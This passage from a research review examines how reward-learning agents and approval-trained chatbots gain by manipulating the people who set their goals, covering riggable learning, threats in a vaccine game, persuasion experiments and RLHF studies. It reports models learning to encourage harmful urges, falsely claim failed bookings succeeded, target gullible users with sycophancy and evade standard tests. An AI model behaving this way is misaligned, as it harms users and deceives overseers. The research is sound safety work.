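When the mother says "banker", the father is equally likely to agree or disagree, and the average of the first two rows is exactly R_B, so the child behaves as before. But in a family that favours banking, the supposed true goal now penalises success as a doctor. In another version, both parents write down their answers and the child sees both after choosing whose to follow. The construction then needs twelve impossible environments in which the child's choice changes what the parents have already written. Since the chess process is unriggable, it too has an uninfluenceable counterpart,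 and the optimal policy there is still to swap goals and lose on purpose. The theorem establishes a mathematical equivalence but does not prevent this behaviour.

### Paying to hear the preferred answer

Riggable processes can lead to a worse kind of behaviour. In the earlier example, the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor". Suppose that asking the mother now lowers the child's score by 1 point under either goal.

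| | Ask the mother | Ask the father |
|---|---|---|
| Score by the banker goal | 9 | 10 |
| Score by the doctor goal | 0 | 1 |

Asking the father scores 1 point more whichever goal is right. But a child who asks the mother adopts the banker goal and scores 9, while a child who asks the father adopts the doctor goal and scores 1. An agent that maximises V therefore asks the mother, and it would accept any penalty below 9 to adopt the banker goal.

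Armstrong and colleagues call this sacrificing reward with certainty, because another policy was guaranteed to score higher on every reward function the agent could have adopted. In the flood example, an agent might spend part of the town's fund on a campaign to change the residents' minds, leaving less money for any plan, including the one it persuaded them to want.

Theorem 7 shows that a learning process is riggable if and only if some affine relabelling of its rewards makes the optimal policy sacrifice reward with certainty. An agent that follows an optimal policy therefore never makes this sacrifice if its process is unriggable. If the process is riggable, the agent might still avoid the sacrifice under its current rewards. A relabelling replaces each candidate reward function with another and leaves the rest of the learning process unchanged. It is affine if it turns a mixture of two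 reward functions into the same mixture of their replacements. Multiplying every score on one goal by 20 is an example.

The proof builds a table like the child's. If a process is riggable, there is some point at which two actions, a and a′, lead to different expected reward functions, R_1 and R_2. The relabelling gives them these scores:

| | After a | After a′ |
|---|---|---|
| Relabelled R_1 | 1 | 2 |
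| Relabelled R_2 | −1 | 0 |

Action a leads to R_1 and a score of 1, while a′ leads to R_2 and a score of 0, so the agent takes a. Yet every candidate reward function gives a′ one point more than a. The proof sets the scores of all other actions to 0 so that none of them can beat a.

Conversely, relabelling an unriggable process leaves it unriggable, so no relabelling can make its optimal policy sacrifice reward in this way.

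The relabelling in the proof is artificial, and the theorem gives no estimate of how often ordinary reward functions lead to this behaviour. But the theorem means that good behaviour under one set of rewards is weak evidence that a learning process is safe, especially if designers chose the scale of each reward arbitrarily.

### The goal in the envelope

Armstrong and colleagues also show how to make any learning process uninfluenceable. In their example, an envelope contains the agent's goal. If someone wrote the goal an hour ago, the agent can only find out what it is, but if someone will write it an hour from now, the agent can write its own goal first. To prevent this, they have the agent pursue the goal that people would have written if they had never switched the agent on. The agent can still put its own note in the envelope, but it gains nothing by doing so, because the note isn't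 evidence of what people would have written.

To turn this into a formula, choose a default policy π_0, such as staying switched off. For each environment, work out which histories the default policy would produce and which goals the original learning process would have drawn from them:

P(R | η, μ) = Σ_h_n P(h_n | π_0, μ) P(R | h_n, ρ)

The agent's actual policy doesn't appear in this expression, so the agent can look for evidence about what would have happened under the default, but its actions can't change that.

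Armstrong and colleagues tested the method in a small grid. A robot can go north to collect money, worth 10 under the banker goal, or south to collect a stethoscope, worth 1 under the doctor goal. The father stands one square west of the robot's starting point, and the mother stands two squares east. The robot asks a parent which goal to adopt by entering that parent's square, and each move reduces the reward by 0.1 under either goal. A standard agent adopts the first answer it gets. If it never asks, its reward is split evenly between the two goals. The counterfactual agent's default policy is to walk east to the mother, so its correct goal is whatever she would say. The researchers trained both agents with Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action by trial and error, and ran each set-up 1,000 times.

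| What the parents would say | Standard agent, by its own count | Standard agent, by the mother's answer | Counterfactual agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Independent answers | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| Same answer, career unknown | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

In the first row, both agents know that the mother will say "banker". The counterfactual agent reaches the money in one move. The standard agent can't adopt the banker goal until it hears her say it, and its round trip takes five moves.

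When both parents would say "doctor", the standard agent avoids asking. An answer would commit it to a goal worth at most 1. If it doesn't ask, it can take the money and count half of the 10 points, less 0.1 for the move. By the goal that either parent would have given it, the money is worth nothing, so its true score is −0.1. (An agent rewarded for people's approval might similarly avoid asking a question if it expects the answer to be inconvenient.)

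When the answers are independent, the standard agent asks the father because he is closer. By its own count, it scores 9.7 if he says "banker" and 0.7 if he says "doctor", which averages 5.2. Half the time, the mother would have disagreed with him, so the agent brings back the wrong item and scores −0.3. Its true average is (5.2 − 0.3) / 2 = 2.45. The counterfactual agent walks farther to ask the mother and averages 5.0. In the last row, the parents always agree, so both agents ask the father.

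The results for independent answers depend heavily on the default policy. The mother's answer is correct only because the default policy walks to her. If it had walked to the father, the standard agent would have asked the right parent and its true score would have been 5.2. The second row doesn't depend on the default, since both parents would have said "doctor". It is the clearest evidence in the experiment that an influenceable process leads to bad behaviour.

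### What the remedy costs

The counterfactual method also makes the goal hard for people to change. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that a learning process people can modify while the agent is running will "almost certainly be riggable", because the agent can affect whether and how they modify it. To rule this out, designers have to get the process right before the agent starts running. In the flood example, suppose the agent shows the residents an accurate map and two of them change their minds about how much to spend. If the agent pursues what they would have wanted had it been switched off, it will act as if they had never seen the map.

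Designers also have to specify the counterfactual. If it is "if we had not turned you on", people might have pressed the switch, got no response, and put a fault report in the envelope. A default policy that has the agent ask a neutral question avoids this, but somebody must then decide what counts as neutral. Even "asking a parent" needs definitions of "asking" and "parent" that the agent can't satisfy in some unintended way. Armstrong and colleagues leave that problem open and suggest looking for "almost unriggable" processes that people could still modify.

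*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) compares the counterfactual method with direct learning, in which the agent treats what people tell it as evidence about a fixed set of true preferences. In one example, a robot collects rocks and diamonds for a user. It can ask an expert, who knows which of these the user wants, or a fool, who is happy with anything. A robot that takes every answer at face value will usually go to the fool, because it then earns reward for collecting both. The fool plays the same role as Armstrong's yes-men, except that the robot doesn't have to turn him into one. A direct learner that knows the fool would approve of anything gains nothing by asking him.

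The agent has to get this knowledge from its designers, however, who must specify how likely each answer is, given the user's true preferences and the situation in which the user or adviser answered. The agent can't learn these probabilities from data within the model, because it never observes the true preferences to compare with the answers. If the designers give the fool the same credibility as the expert, the agent may consult both and average what they say. The counterfactual method partly avoids this problem, because an agent can learn from experience how people respond and then predict what they would have said under the default policy. Both methods can take a lot of computation, and both can lead the agent to ignore a genuine correction. A direct learner, for example, will disregard a correction that it wrongly judges uninformative.

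Neither method removes the agent's incentive to get more information. This incentive is mostly desirable, but Everitt and colleagues point out that an agent could act on it by forcefully interrogating the user.

They also describe an agent that people can still correct. It plans with its current reward function as if that function would never change. Under certain assumptions, it gains nothing by causing or preventing a change of goal, including by influencing the user. But it also doesn't protect its goal or the user's ability to correct it. In one version of the rocks and diamonds grid, some tiles reverse the robot's reward when it steps on them, and this agent will walk over them if they lie on its shortest route. It may also end up in a position where it can't achieve the next goal it receives.

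*Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) proposes changing the goal itself so that the agent accepts updates. The agent can freely reject any update. The method scores each action as if the agent were going to reject updates, then adds a small bonus, δ, if it accepts them. Accepting is therefore always slightly better, and the agent has no reason to use resources to stop people from sending an update. This preserves people's ability to correct the agent, but they may correct it badly if it has already changed what they think.

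### A fixed goal can still reward influence

Uninfluenceable learning stops the agent from choosing its goal, but the agent can still change people if the goal rewards that. In the flood example, the formula for agreement stays the same whatever the agent does, so a learning process that always returns that formula is uninfluenceable. The agent can still earn a perfect score by moving all five residents to one point.

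Armstrong and colleagues note that we can't tell whether a learning process is riggable from the overall reward function the agent ends up maximising. A designer could describe the same agent as learning what the residents want or as maximising a fixed agreement score, and the process would count as riggable only under the first description. Unriggability protects the residents only if the ideal shares are part of the goal that the agent learns. If the goal used the shares that residents would have favoured without the agent, the best proposal would be the plain compromise, and the agent would gain nothing by changing anyone's mind.

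Even an assistant that shares a person's goal may gain by controlling what she sees. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (2024) studies assistants that must learn a human's preferences when neither side sees everything. If the human picks whatever has the best immediate reward, the assistant can have an incentive to interfere with her observations. This incentive disappears if she plays optimally or has a separate channel for communicating her preferences, which suggests that the assistant interferes partly to learn from her choices. An assistant may also hide information to make a decision easier for someone who makes more mistakes when she has all of it. In an experimental model, assistants with more private information had a stronger incentive to interfere. Interfering let them communicate that information but also destroyed information that was useful to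 the human.

### When the feedback is for another agent

So far, the agent has had a reason to distort only the feedback that sets its own goal. When several people each have an agent, one person's agent can also gain by distorting the feedback that another person gives to their own agent. *On Agent Incentives to Manipulate Human Feedback in Multi-Agent Reward Learning Scenarios* (Ward, Toni and Belardinelli, 2022) illustrates this with a game about vaccines.

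Two teams, M (the manipulator) and T (the target), each consist of a human and an AI agent. There are two types of vaccine, and human j has a preference θ_j between 0 and 1. If the agents make N_1 vaccines of type one and N_2 of type two, team j receives

R_j = θ_j N_1 + (1 − θ_j) N_2

The agents don't know either θ. Each human states which type they prefer, and the agents then make either 90 vaccines of one type or 50 of each.

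Suppose M's human has θ = 0.8. To team M, 90 type-one vaccines are worth 72, 50 of each type are worth 50, and 90 type-two vaccines are worth 18. If T's human prefers type two and says so, T's agent will learn a goal that is bad for team M. But M's agent can threaten to destroy all the vaccines. T's human then does best by giving in and withholding honest feedback, so T's agent never learns what its own human wants. In an informal version of the paper, Ward (2022) instead has M's agent poison T's human so that they give no feedback at all.

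Making M's agent an uninfluenceable learner of its own human's goal wouldn't remove this incentive, because M's agent gains by changing what T's agent learns. In a 2021 talk on the same problem, Ward says an agent has an incentive to manipulate someone if it can gain by changing their decision and can also affect their reward. Under the informal paper's definition, the other party must also end up worse off. If they end up better off, the incentive is to cooperate. Neither definition requires covert influence, though Carroll and colleagues would call an open threat coercion.

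Ward also proves that extreme manipulation would make feedback useless. If a manipulator can make someone behave in any way it chooses, and its choice doesn't depend on who they are or what they want, their behaviour carries no information about their preferences. Ward expects the loss to be smaller in practice, since manipulators rarely have that much control. If some people are easier to push towards certain behaviour than others, an observer who knows this can still learn something about them.

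Ward, Toni and Belardinelli propose giving agents a shared-value prior, the assumption that all humans want similar things. In the vaccine game, this is |θ_M − θ_T| < ε for some small ε. The other human's honest answer then helps M's agent work out what M wants, and a threat would destroy that information.

They find that the prior removes the incentive to manipulate when ε is at most 1/18. Fifty vaccines of each type are worth 50 to anyone. Ninety of type one are worth 90θ, which exceeds 50 only if θ is above 5/9, and ninety of type two are worth more than 50 only if θ is below 4/9. If the humans name different types, one has θ above 1/2 and the other below it. If their preferences also differ by less than 1/18, both must lie between 4/9 and 5/9, where 50 of each is best for both teams. For example, a human with θ = 0.52 gets 50 from the mixed batch but only 46.8 from ninety vaccines of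 type one. M's agent would have lost those 3.2 points by forcing the other human to say "type one".

The assumption may be false. If the humans' real preferences are 0.8 and 0.2, an agent with this prior will take their disagreement to mean that both are nearly indifferent. It will favour 50 of each, and its own human will get 50 instead of 72. Ward and his co-authors defend the assumption as realistic in general settings, and argue that designers have a selfish reason to adopt it, because it gives their agents more information about their own rewards. Ward notes in the informal version that this reason holds only where the assumption is correct.

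Even if the prior is correct, an agent may gain more from influencing someone than from observing them. Some manipulation is also informative, since how a person responds to a threat reveals something about what they value. The prior could even lead an agent to interrogate the other human for all the information it can get.

In a comment on the informal version, the AI researcher Rohin Shah objected that the solution is temporary at best. Once M's agent has learned all it can about its own human, it gains nothing more from the other human's honest answers and can start manipulating that human. Shah was already wary of building a potentially false assumption into agents, and thought it particularly bad to do so for a temporary benefit. Ward agreed and was unsure whether to endorse the prior, but he thought assumptions of this type, which encourage agents to cooperate, were the right kind of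 solution. He suggested keeping agents uncertain for longer, for example by modelling the human as unsure of their own preferences or as having preferences that change over time.

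## How far can AI systems change what people think and want?

In the formal examples, agents poison people, threaten them or turn them into fanatics. A chatbot influences people mostly through words, so what it gains by influencing them depends on how much words can persuade them. Researchers have measured this in large randomised experiments, mostly about politics.

The experiments don't all measure the same thing. If a resident in the flood example moves from 0.2 to 0.5 after talking to an agent, she may have changed her beliefs, her underlying preferences or only her answer. Readers can't tell which if the study records only the number.

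### One conversation

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest set of experiments, in which 76,977 UK adults discussed political issues with one of 19 language models. Participants rated their agreement with a policy statement from 0 to 100 before and after talking for about nine minutes with a model instructed to persuade them. Compared with a control group, the average set-up moved opinions by 9.4 points. Conversations were 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message written by the same model. One month after talking to GPT-4o, participants retained 36% to 42% of the initial shift.

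AI models changed people's opinions more than expert human debaters did in a study by Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. The researchers recruited 56 elite debaters, paid them to research the issues and offered prizes of up to £1,000. The debaters moved opinions by 8.3 points, and the AI models moved opinions by 4.6 points more. The models' replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited a model to the debaters' length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had practised against the AI.

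The same researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later, and 2,782 of them re-rated their opinions. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero.

So most of the effect of one conversation wears off within a year. This makes less difference to the agent than to the person if the developer collects a thumbs-up at the end of the chat, because the agent then gets its full reward before the effect fades. But an agent with a long horizon would probably have to keep influencing the person to keep benefiting.

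### Opinions, beliefs and actions

Both sets of experiments measured reported opinion, but much of the change probably came from new beliefs. In the experiments with debaters, the number of checkable factual claims per conversation accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness between conditions. This is a correlation, but it fits with trials that measured belief directly. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) reports that AI dialogues reduced belief in conspiracy theories by an average of 0.45 standard deviations across nine trials. People who change their minds about the facts may support a different policy to achieve the same goals.

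AI can also change what people do without changing their opinions much. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) used as its main outcome whether people signed a real petition with their name and email address. Across two experiments with 14,779 UK adults, a conversation with a persuasive AI raised the signing rate by 12.8 percentage points in the first and 19.7 in the second. The conditions that changed opinions most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. Opinions changed mainly among people who had not supported the petition, while the extra signatures came mainly from people who already did. An agent rewarded for clicks or votes could therefore raise its score by getting people to act on views they already hold.

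These effects on behaviour may be short-lived too. In a separate experiment from the study with debaters, researchers gave people a £1 bonus and let them donate any of it to Save the Children. Talking to an AI raised the average donation by 21 pence, and talking to a professional fundraiser raised it by 7 pence. About four and a half months later, when the researchers offered participants another £1, neither effect was detectable.

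Evidence on moral values is much more limited. Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, asked 53 people to rate how immoral various acts were on a nine-point scale. A chatbot then argued for leniency if the rating was above five and for strictness if it was below. When it argued for leniency, ratings fell from 7.5 to 7.0, and were 6.8 two weeks later. When it argued for strictness, which it did with only 26 people, ratings rose from 3.2 to 4.4, and were 4.7 two weeks later.

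In this design, some movement towards the middle would occur even without persuasion, because unusually high ratings tend to fall when people answer again and unusually low ones tend to rise. The control ratings averaged close to the middle, where such drift would largely cancel out. Teng and colleagues report that additional analyses ruled this explanation out. Even so, people can change their verdicts on a few scenarios without changing their values, and the chatbot had no consistent effect on how severely people wanted to punish the acts.

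### What training for persuasion adds

In their 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues also tried to make models more persuasive. They trained a reward model on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's mind. At each turn, the chatbot generated at least 12 replies and sent the one with the highest predicted effect. This is close to how developers use reward models that predict approval, except that this one only selected replies and didn't retrain the chatbot.

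The method added 2.3 points to the persuasiveness of open models. It raised the small model Llama-3.1-8B from about 6 points to about 9, level with GPT-4o, a much larger commercial model. Commercial models gained only 0.6 points on average, perhaps because their candidate replies were too similar for selection to help much. Training on 9,000 of the most persuasive dialogues had no significant effect on persuasiveness. Tailoring arguments to the individual added just 0.4 points, although many people fear this technique most. The researchers estimated that the best combination of model, prompt and training would move opinions by 15.9 points, and by 26.5 among people who were initially opposed.

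More persuasive set-ups were usually less accurate. In the most persuasive ones, 30% of factual claims were inaccurate, compared with 16% on average. Using the reward model to select open models' replies reduced their share of accurate claims by 2.2 percentage points. Telling one version of GPT-4o to argue with facts and evidence reduced its share of accurate claims from 78% to 62%.

The false claims don't seem to have been what persuaded people. When the researchers told a model to make information up, it made more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. More likely, a model pushed to produce many claims produces more inaccurate ones. The trade-off between accuracy and persuasiveness isn't inevitable, since training on persuasive dialogues made the open models more accurate without making them less persuasive.

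People hardly noticed the inaccuracy. In the study with debaters, participants' sense that their partner had lied was almost uncorrelated (0.05) with the share of the partner's claims that were false. This is worrying for agreement rewards, because a reward based on people's reactions would do little to discourage false claims.

### Weeks of use

Few experiments have studied repeated use so far, and most are short. *Tailored to you* (2026), for example, followed 992 people who asked a language model for advice every day for five days. People who used a personalised model came to seek advice and share information differently from those who used a standard one. Three larger trials lasted four to eight weeks.

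Velez and colleagues built a chatbot and gave 3,160 registered US voters four weeks to get used to it. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot secretly argued against each user's view on universal basic income (a regular payment to everyone) whenever the subject came up naturally. This moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, while a single openly persuasive conversation moved opinions in another group by 0.36. The researchers estimate that in a ballot on the payment, the open conversation would have shifted the vote by 21 percentage points and the eight weeks of secret arguing by 1 point, which is indistinguishable from zero.

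One reason is that the chatbot rarely raised basic income. It did so in about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the group never saw it come up, even though the researchers had added economic news and suggested topics to create openings. But rarity doesn't fully explain the result. Among people who received at least one persuasive message, the estimated effect was still only 0.068 standard deviations, and people whose conversations offered more openings were no more persuaded. A passing remark is also much less persuasive than a full argument. Users rated the chatbot as slightly more biased and were less willing to recommend it.

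This is reassuring about a company that quietly edits its chatbot's instructions, but less so about an agent that helps a group reach agreement. The group has come to discuss the issue on which the agent is trying to change their minds, so the open conversation is the better comparison. The secret chatbot also followed a fixed, deliberately restrained instruction, and training could find more persuasive methods. In a further test, Velez and colleagues gave the same opening messages to the secret and the open persuader and scored the replies with a reward model that predicts user preferences. The secret persuader's replies scored 0.41 standard deviations higher. Rewarding approval may therefore discourage open persuasion more than subtle persuasion.

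The other two long trials are about what people want from AI itself. In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned people to talk to ChatGPT about personal, non-personal or open-ended topics for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. Before and after the trial, participants said whether they would choose to discuss personal issues with an AI, and whether they would choose to discuss them with a human.

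| Topic of the daily chats | Would choose an AI, before and after | Would choose a human, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6% → 43.2% | 82.6% → 72.3% |
| Open-ended | 24.9% → 34.4% | 80.5% → 75.1% |
| Non-personal | 20.2% → 19.0% | 83.1% → 81.6% |

The groups differed at the start, though the analysis adjusted for this, and the results cover only 981 of the 2,539 people who enrolled. Participants reported what they would choose, but the study did not track whom they turned to. The change may also partly reflect new beliefs about AI. In the same paper's laboratory experiments, five minutes with a chatbot convinced people that AI was more supportive than they had expected. Someone who learns this may want the same kind of support as before but look for it elsewhere.

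*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) has results that are harder to explain this way. The researchers altered a language model's internal activity to make it more or less eager to form a relationship with the user, then randomly assigned 2,028 UK adults to talk to one of the versions every weekday for four weeks. At first, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging, on a 100-point scale, than the versions that avoided relationships. By the twentieth session, the gap had narrowed to 4 points. Yet users of the relationship-seeking versions finished the month 5.8 points more inclined to seek AI companionship in future, and felt sadder when conversations ended. In a separate trial of 1,506 people, a single conversation had no such effect on plans to seek companionship when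 they were measured a month later.

Psychologists distinguish liking something from wanting it, and 23% of participants in the long trial came to want the AI more while liking it less. If they had just discovered that AI was good company, liking should have risen too. Their emotional and social health also didn't improve relative to users of the other versions. This is the closest evidence so far that using an AI can change an underlying preference, although it rests on self-reports. It also bears directly on agreement rewards. Kirk and colleagues point out that developers usually collect ratings after brief interactions, when a relationship-seeking model looks most appealing.

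### Was there an original preference?

All of these experiments compare answers given before and after an intervention, but the first answer may not be a preference the person already held. Decades of psychological research, which *Constructive Alignment* reviews, suggest that people often form a preference when someone asks for it. In an experiment by Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, people looked more favourably on a medical treatment when they heard how many patients survive rather than how many die, though the odds were the same. People can also express different preferences depending on whether they choose between options, rate them or put a price on them, and the order of survey questions affects the answers.

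People tend to value an option more after choosing it and less after rejecting it, especially if their initial preference was weak. For example, a resident with no firm view about flood defences might say 0.2 if asked to divide the town's fund, or imply a higher figure if asked what a dry house is worth to her. She might then grow attached to whichever answer she gave.

This doesn't undermine the experiments' estimates of cause and effect. Both groups answer the same questions, so any difference between them comes from the conversation. But the experiments can't show whether a conversation overrode a settled view or helped someone form a view where they hardly had one. Velez and colleagues chose basic income partly because few Americans have firm opinions about it. Some preferences are also harder to change than others. *Constructive Alignment* separates passing wants from goals, identities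 and abstract values such as security and benevolence, and the values are relatively persistent. Most persuasion experiments have tested opinions about policies, which are probably easier to change.

### Deliberative polls as a yardstick

If the original answer is an unreliable baseline, researchers could instead compare an AI's influence with influence that most people consider fair. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) proposes using deliberative polls for this. In a deliberative poll, a random sample of citizens state their views, read balanced briefing materials, discuss the issues in small groups, question experts who disagree, and then state their views again. People may agree that this is a good way to change opinions even if they disagree about which way opinions should change.

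The researchers took 65 proposals from four American polls held between 2019 and 2023, on subjects including taxes, voting, energy and chatbots. They had 4,088 US participants talk to one of six models about one of these topics or, in the control group, about travel. They instructed the models to discuss the proposals but not to persuade anyone. For each proposal, the researchers compared the average shift in the chats with the average shift in the poll. These shifts were positively correlated, both for the chatbot proposals and for the rest, but the travel chats showed no such correlation. The six models had similar effects.

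The match was only partial, because the polls had narrowed the gap between Democrats and Republicans by 0.31 points on a ten-point scale, while the AI conversations left it unchanged. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that sycophancy might be the reason, since a chatbot may challenge people less than a neighbour who disagrees with them, but they didn't test this.

The yardstick has other limits. Somebody has to select the briefing materials, and no selection is entirely neutral. The data come only from the United States. Polls also go out of date, and the researchers left out immigration because too much had changed since the last poll. A model might also move people away from the poll result for a good reason, such as a relevant fact that the briefing omitted.

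More fundamentally, the comparison covers where opinions end up but not how they got there. A model could produce the same average shift as a poll by misleading people, and the average can hide that it pushed individuals in opposite directions. Hewitt and colleagues advise against training models to match the polls. A model trained that way would have a new proxy to maximise, which it could still do by manipulating people.

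## Do language models trained on human approval manipulate the people who approve?

In most of the persuasion experiments, researchers told a chatbot to change people's minds. Developers who train a model on approval give it no such instruction, so any manipulation must develop because it earns better ratings. It develops quickly in training with simulated users. There is less evidence from real products, but it includes a ChatGPT update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025 because the model had become too agreeable.

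### Where a model can affect its own ratings

RLHF usually starts from a model that has been through two earlier stages. In pre-training, it learns to predict the next word in a huge collection of text. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), it learns to imitate good answers to instructions. RLHF then has four steps:

1. The model writes several answers to each prompt.
2. People, or AI models standing in for them, compare the answers and pick the better one.
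3. Developers train a reward model r to predict these choices. The usual formula, called Bradley–Terry, gives the probability that answer y beats answer y′ on prompt x as σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y′)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^−t). An answer that scores one point higher should win 73% of the time.
4. Training adjusts the chatbot's policy π to earn a high reward without straying too far from the policy it started with, π_base. It maximises the expected value of r minus (1/β) × KL(π ‖ π_base), where KL measures how much the two policies differ. A larger β means stronger optimisation.

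The model writes the answers in step 1, so people can only choose among those. In step 2, an answer can win by being flattering or convincing instead of correct. Steps 3 and 4 then reinforce whatever the winning answers had in common. Many developers repeat the cycle, using the altered model to write the next batch of answers.

A model usually knows nothing about the paid annotator who will judge its answer, so it can only learn tactics that work on annotators in general. Williams and Carroll point out that this protection disappears when developers train on thumbs-up clicks from users. The model can then learn about the user from the conversation, or from stored notes on earlier ones, and adapt its tactics to them.

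### Training on simulated users

Williams and Carroll trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chatbot that had already been through safety training. Another language model played the users and rated each reply from 1 to 10. The researchers treated the best-rated sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-up and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down, updated the chatbot on these, and repeated the process with the updated chatbot. They used four tasks:

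| Task | What the simulated users were like | What the chatbot learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy | They described a harmful urge, such as gambling or theft, and liked encouragement | To encourage the urge |
| Booking | They couldn't see that the booking tool had failed, and disliked hearing about errors | To say the booking had succeeded, or to talk them out of it |
| Advice | They were unsure whether to try something harmful, and enjoyed it if they did | To leave out the drawbacks |
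| Politics | Their questions revealed their opinions | To agree strongly, however extreme the opinion |

Before training, the chatbot behaved well in almost all conversations, except for some of those about advice. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training and became more extreme. In one therapy conversation, a pharmacist with a gambling problem was thinking of selling medication from her workplace. The trained chatbot called her plan "clever" and suggested how to keep colleagues from noticing. Models from another family, Gemma 2, also became more harmful, including one with 27 billion parameters.

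Most real people with a gambling problem probably wouldn't reward a chatbot for encouraging it. Williams and Carroll therefore reran the therapy task with a mixed population. Some users were "gameable", meaning harmful replies could win their approval, and the rest rewarded sensible advice. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the chatbot learned to encourage their harmful urges while behaving appropriately with everyone else.

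The rarity of gameable users offers little protection, because a chatbot that can recognise them can manipulate them without losing reward from anyone else. Suppose a harmful reply gains G points of reward with a gameable user and loses L points with anyone else. If the chatbot can't reliably tell users apart, the reply raises its expected reward only when p × G > (1 − p) × L, where p is the probability that the user is gameable. If G and L are equal, a harmful reply lowers expected reward when p is 2%, but raises it once some clue pushes p above 50%.

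In the main experiment, notes about each user openly described the gameable ones as gullible or dependent on the chatbot. The researchers then tried subtler clues, with half the users gameable. In one version, gameable users liked red and the others liked blue. The chatbot learned to target users who liked red faster than it had learned to target "gullible" ones, possibly because the word "gullible" had made it more careful. In another version, nothing distinguished the users at the start, and the chatbot had to work out who was gameable as they talked. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of the others.

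These conversations had only one or two turns, so the chatbot learned to influence users in ways that were rewarded immediately. The researchers also tried conversations of up to ten steps, but training became too unstable to make the chatbot noticeably more harmful.

When they let a trained chatbot reason privately before replying, it almost always justified harmful replies as good for the user, and was often willing to deceive the user for that purpose. This suggests intent, but a model's written reasoning doesn't always reflect how it reached its answer. The selective targeting is stronger evidence of intent because it shows up in what the chatbot did.

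### Tests that missed the problem and remedies that backfired

Standard tests often failed to detect the change. Williams and Carroll used one test for toxic language and two for sycophancy, which measure whether a model changes its quiz answers or its feedback on a piece of work to suit the user. Training often made no difference to the scores, even when every simulated user had been gameable. The chatbot trained with 2% gameable users scored the same as the original model. A general test is unlikely to contain the clues that trigger targeted behaviour. A developer could look for this behaviour in conversations like those used in training, but outsiders usually have no access to those conversations.

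To fix this, the researchers first mixed ordinary safety examples into the training data. This barely reduced the harmful behaviour in the therapy task, even when safety examples made up 75% of the data. It did improve the chatbot's scores on the standard tests, so the chatbot looked safer while still encouraging harmful urges.

They also had a second model, GPT-4o-mini, remove harmful conversations before the chatbot trained on them. This often helped, but none of the four versions they tried worked best in every task. In the therapy and politics tasks, the filter caught most of the blatant cases, but the chatbot could still learn harmful behaviour from borderline conversations that got through. In the booking task, the chatbot stopped falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded and learned to discourage users from booking instead, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit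 New York in such weather. The filter missed much of this, although the researchers had given it access to the failed tool calls and told it that hiding errors was deceptive.

Parts of the set-up are unrealistic. The booking tool always failed, and in the advice task the harmful choice always turned out well for the user. Williams and Carroll wanted to show that manipulation can emerge from this kind of training, and they don't estimate how often it would. For evidence from real people, they cite a study by Jiaxin Wen and colleagues, who found that RLHF can teach models to mislead human annotators about whether answers to factual and coding questions are correct.

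### Can an overseer see the strategy?

A model that manipulates only some people is hard to catch from its replies alone. *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible* (Biddulph and Carroll, 2026) tested whether this strategy becomes visible if a model learns it as written instructions. The simulated users asked about delusional ideas, such as whether new streetlights were there to watch them. Summaries of earlier conversations showed whether each user trusted AI uncritically or was sceptical of it.

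Half the users were trusting, and for them the reward depended only on how strongly the reply agreed with the delusion. For sceptical users, it depended on qualities such as empathy, accurate facts and a more realistic explanation. The researchers built the incentive for targeted sycophancy into the reward and made trusting users common, so the experiment doesn't show how rare such users could be and still be targeted.

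The researchers optimised the same model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, in two ways. Reinforcement learning changed its weights. In prompt optimisation, the weights stayed fixed while a second model repeatedly rewrote the chatbot's instructions to earn more reward. The highest-scoring instructions told the chatbot to sort users into believers and sceptics, validate the believers' ideas and debunk the sceptics'. With these instructions, it agreed with 92% of the trusting users. But the instructions came from a run in which the researchers had told the second model to look for reward hacks and shown it high-scoring replies from a model trained with reinforcement learning. The models used to write instructions seemed unlikely to propose hacks unless asked.

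A sycophantic strategy was much easier to find in the instructions than in the reasoning of models trained with reinforcement learning. Two people checked 15 samples of each, all from cases where the chatbot had agreed with a trusting user's delusion. Both found the strategy in 11 sets of instructions, but one found it in only one sample of reasoning and the other in four.

Deleting the offending passages from the chatbot's instructions made it less sycophantic without any retraining. In one example, the edited instructions told it to reject unfounded ideas compassionately, whoever the user was. However, prompt optimisation generally earned less reward than reinforcement learning, so a developer who relied on it might have to accept a less capable system. In rare cases, instructions also led to reward hacking that they did not describe.

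### Why optimisation amplifies agreement

Ordinary sycophancy doesn't require the model to target anyone. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) derives a condition under which step 4 of RLHF makes a model agree with false beliefs more often.

Take a prompt x in which the user states a false belief. Let A(x, y) be 1 if reply y endorses the belief and 0 if it corrects it. For a fixed reward r, the policy that maximises the objective in step 4 is

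π_β(y | x) = π_base(y | x) × e^(βr(x, y)) / Z

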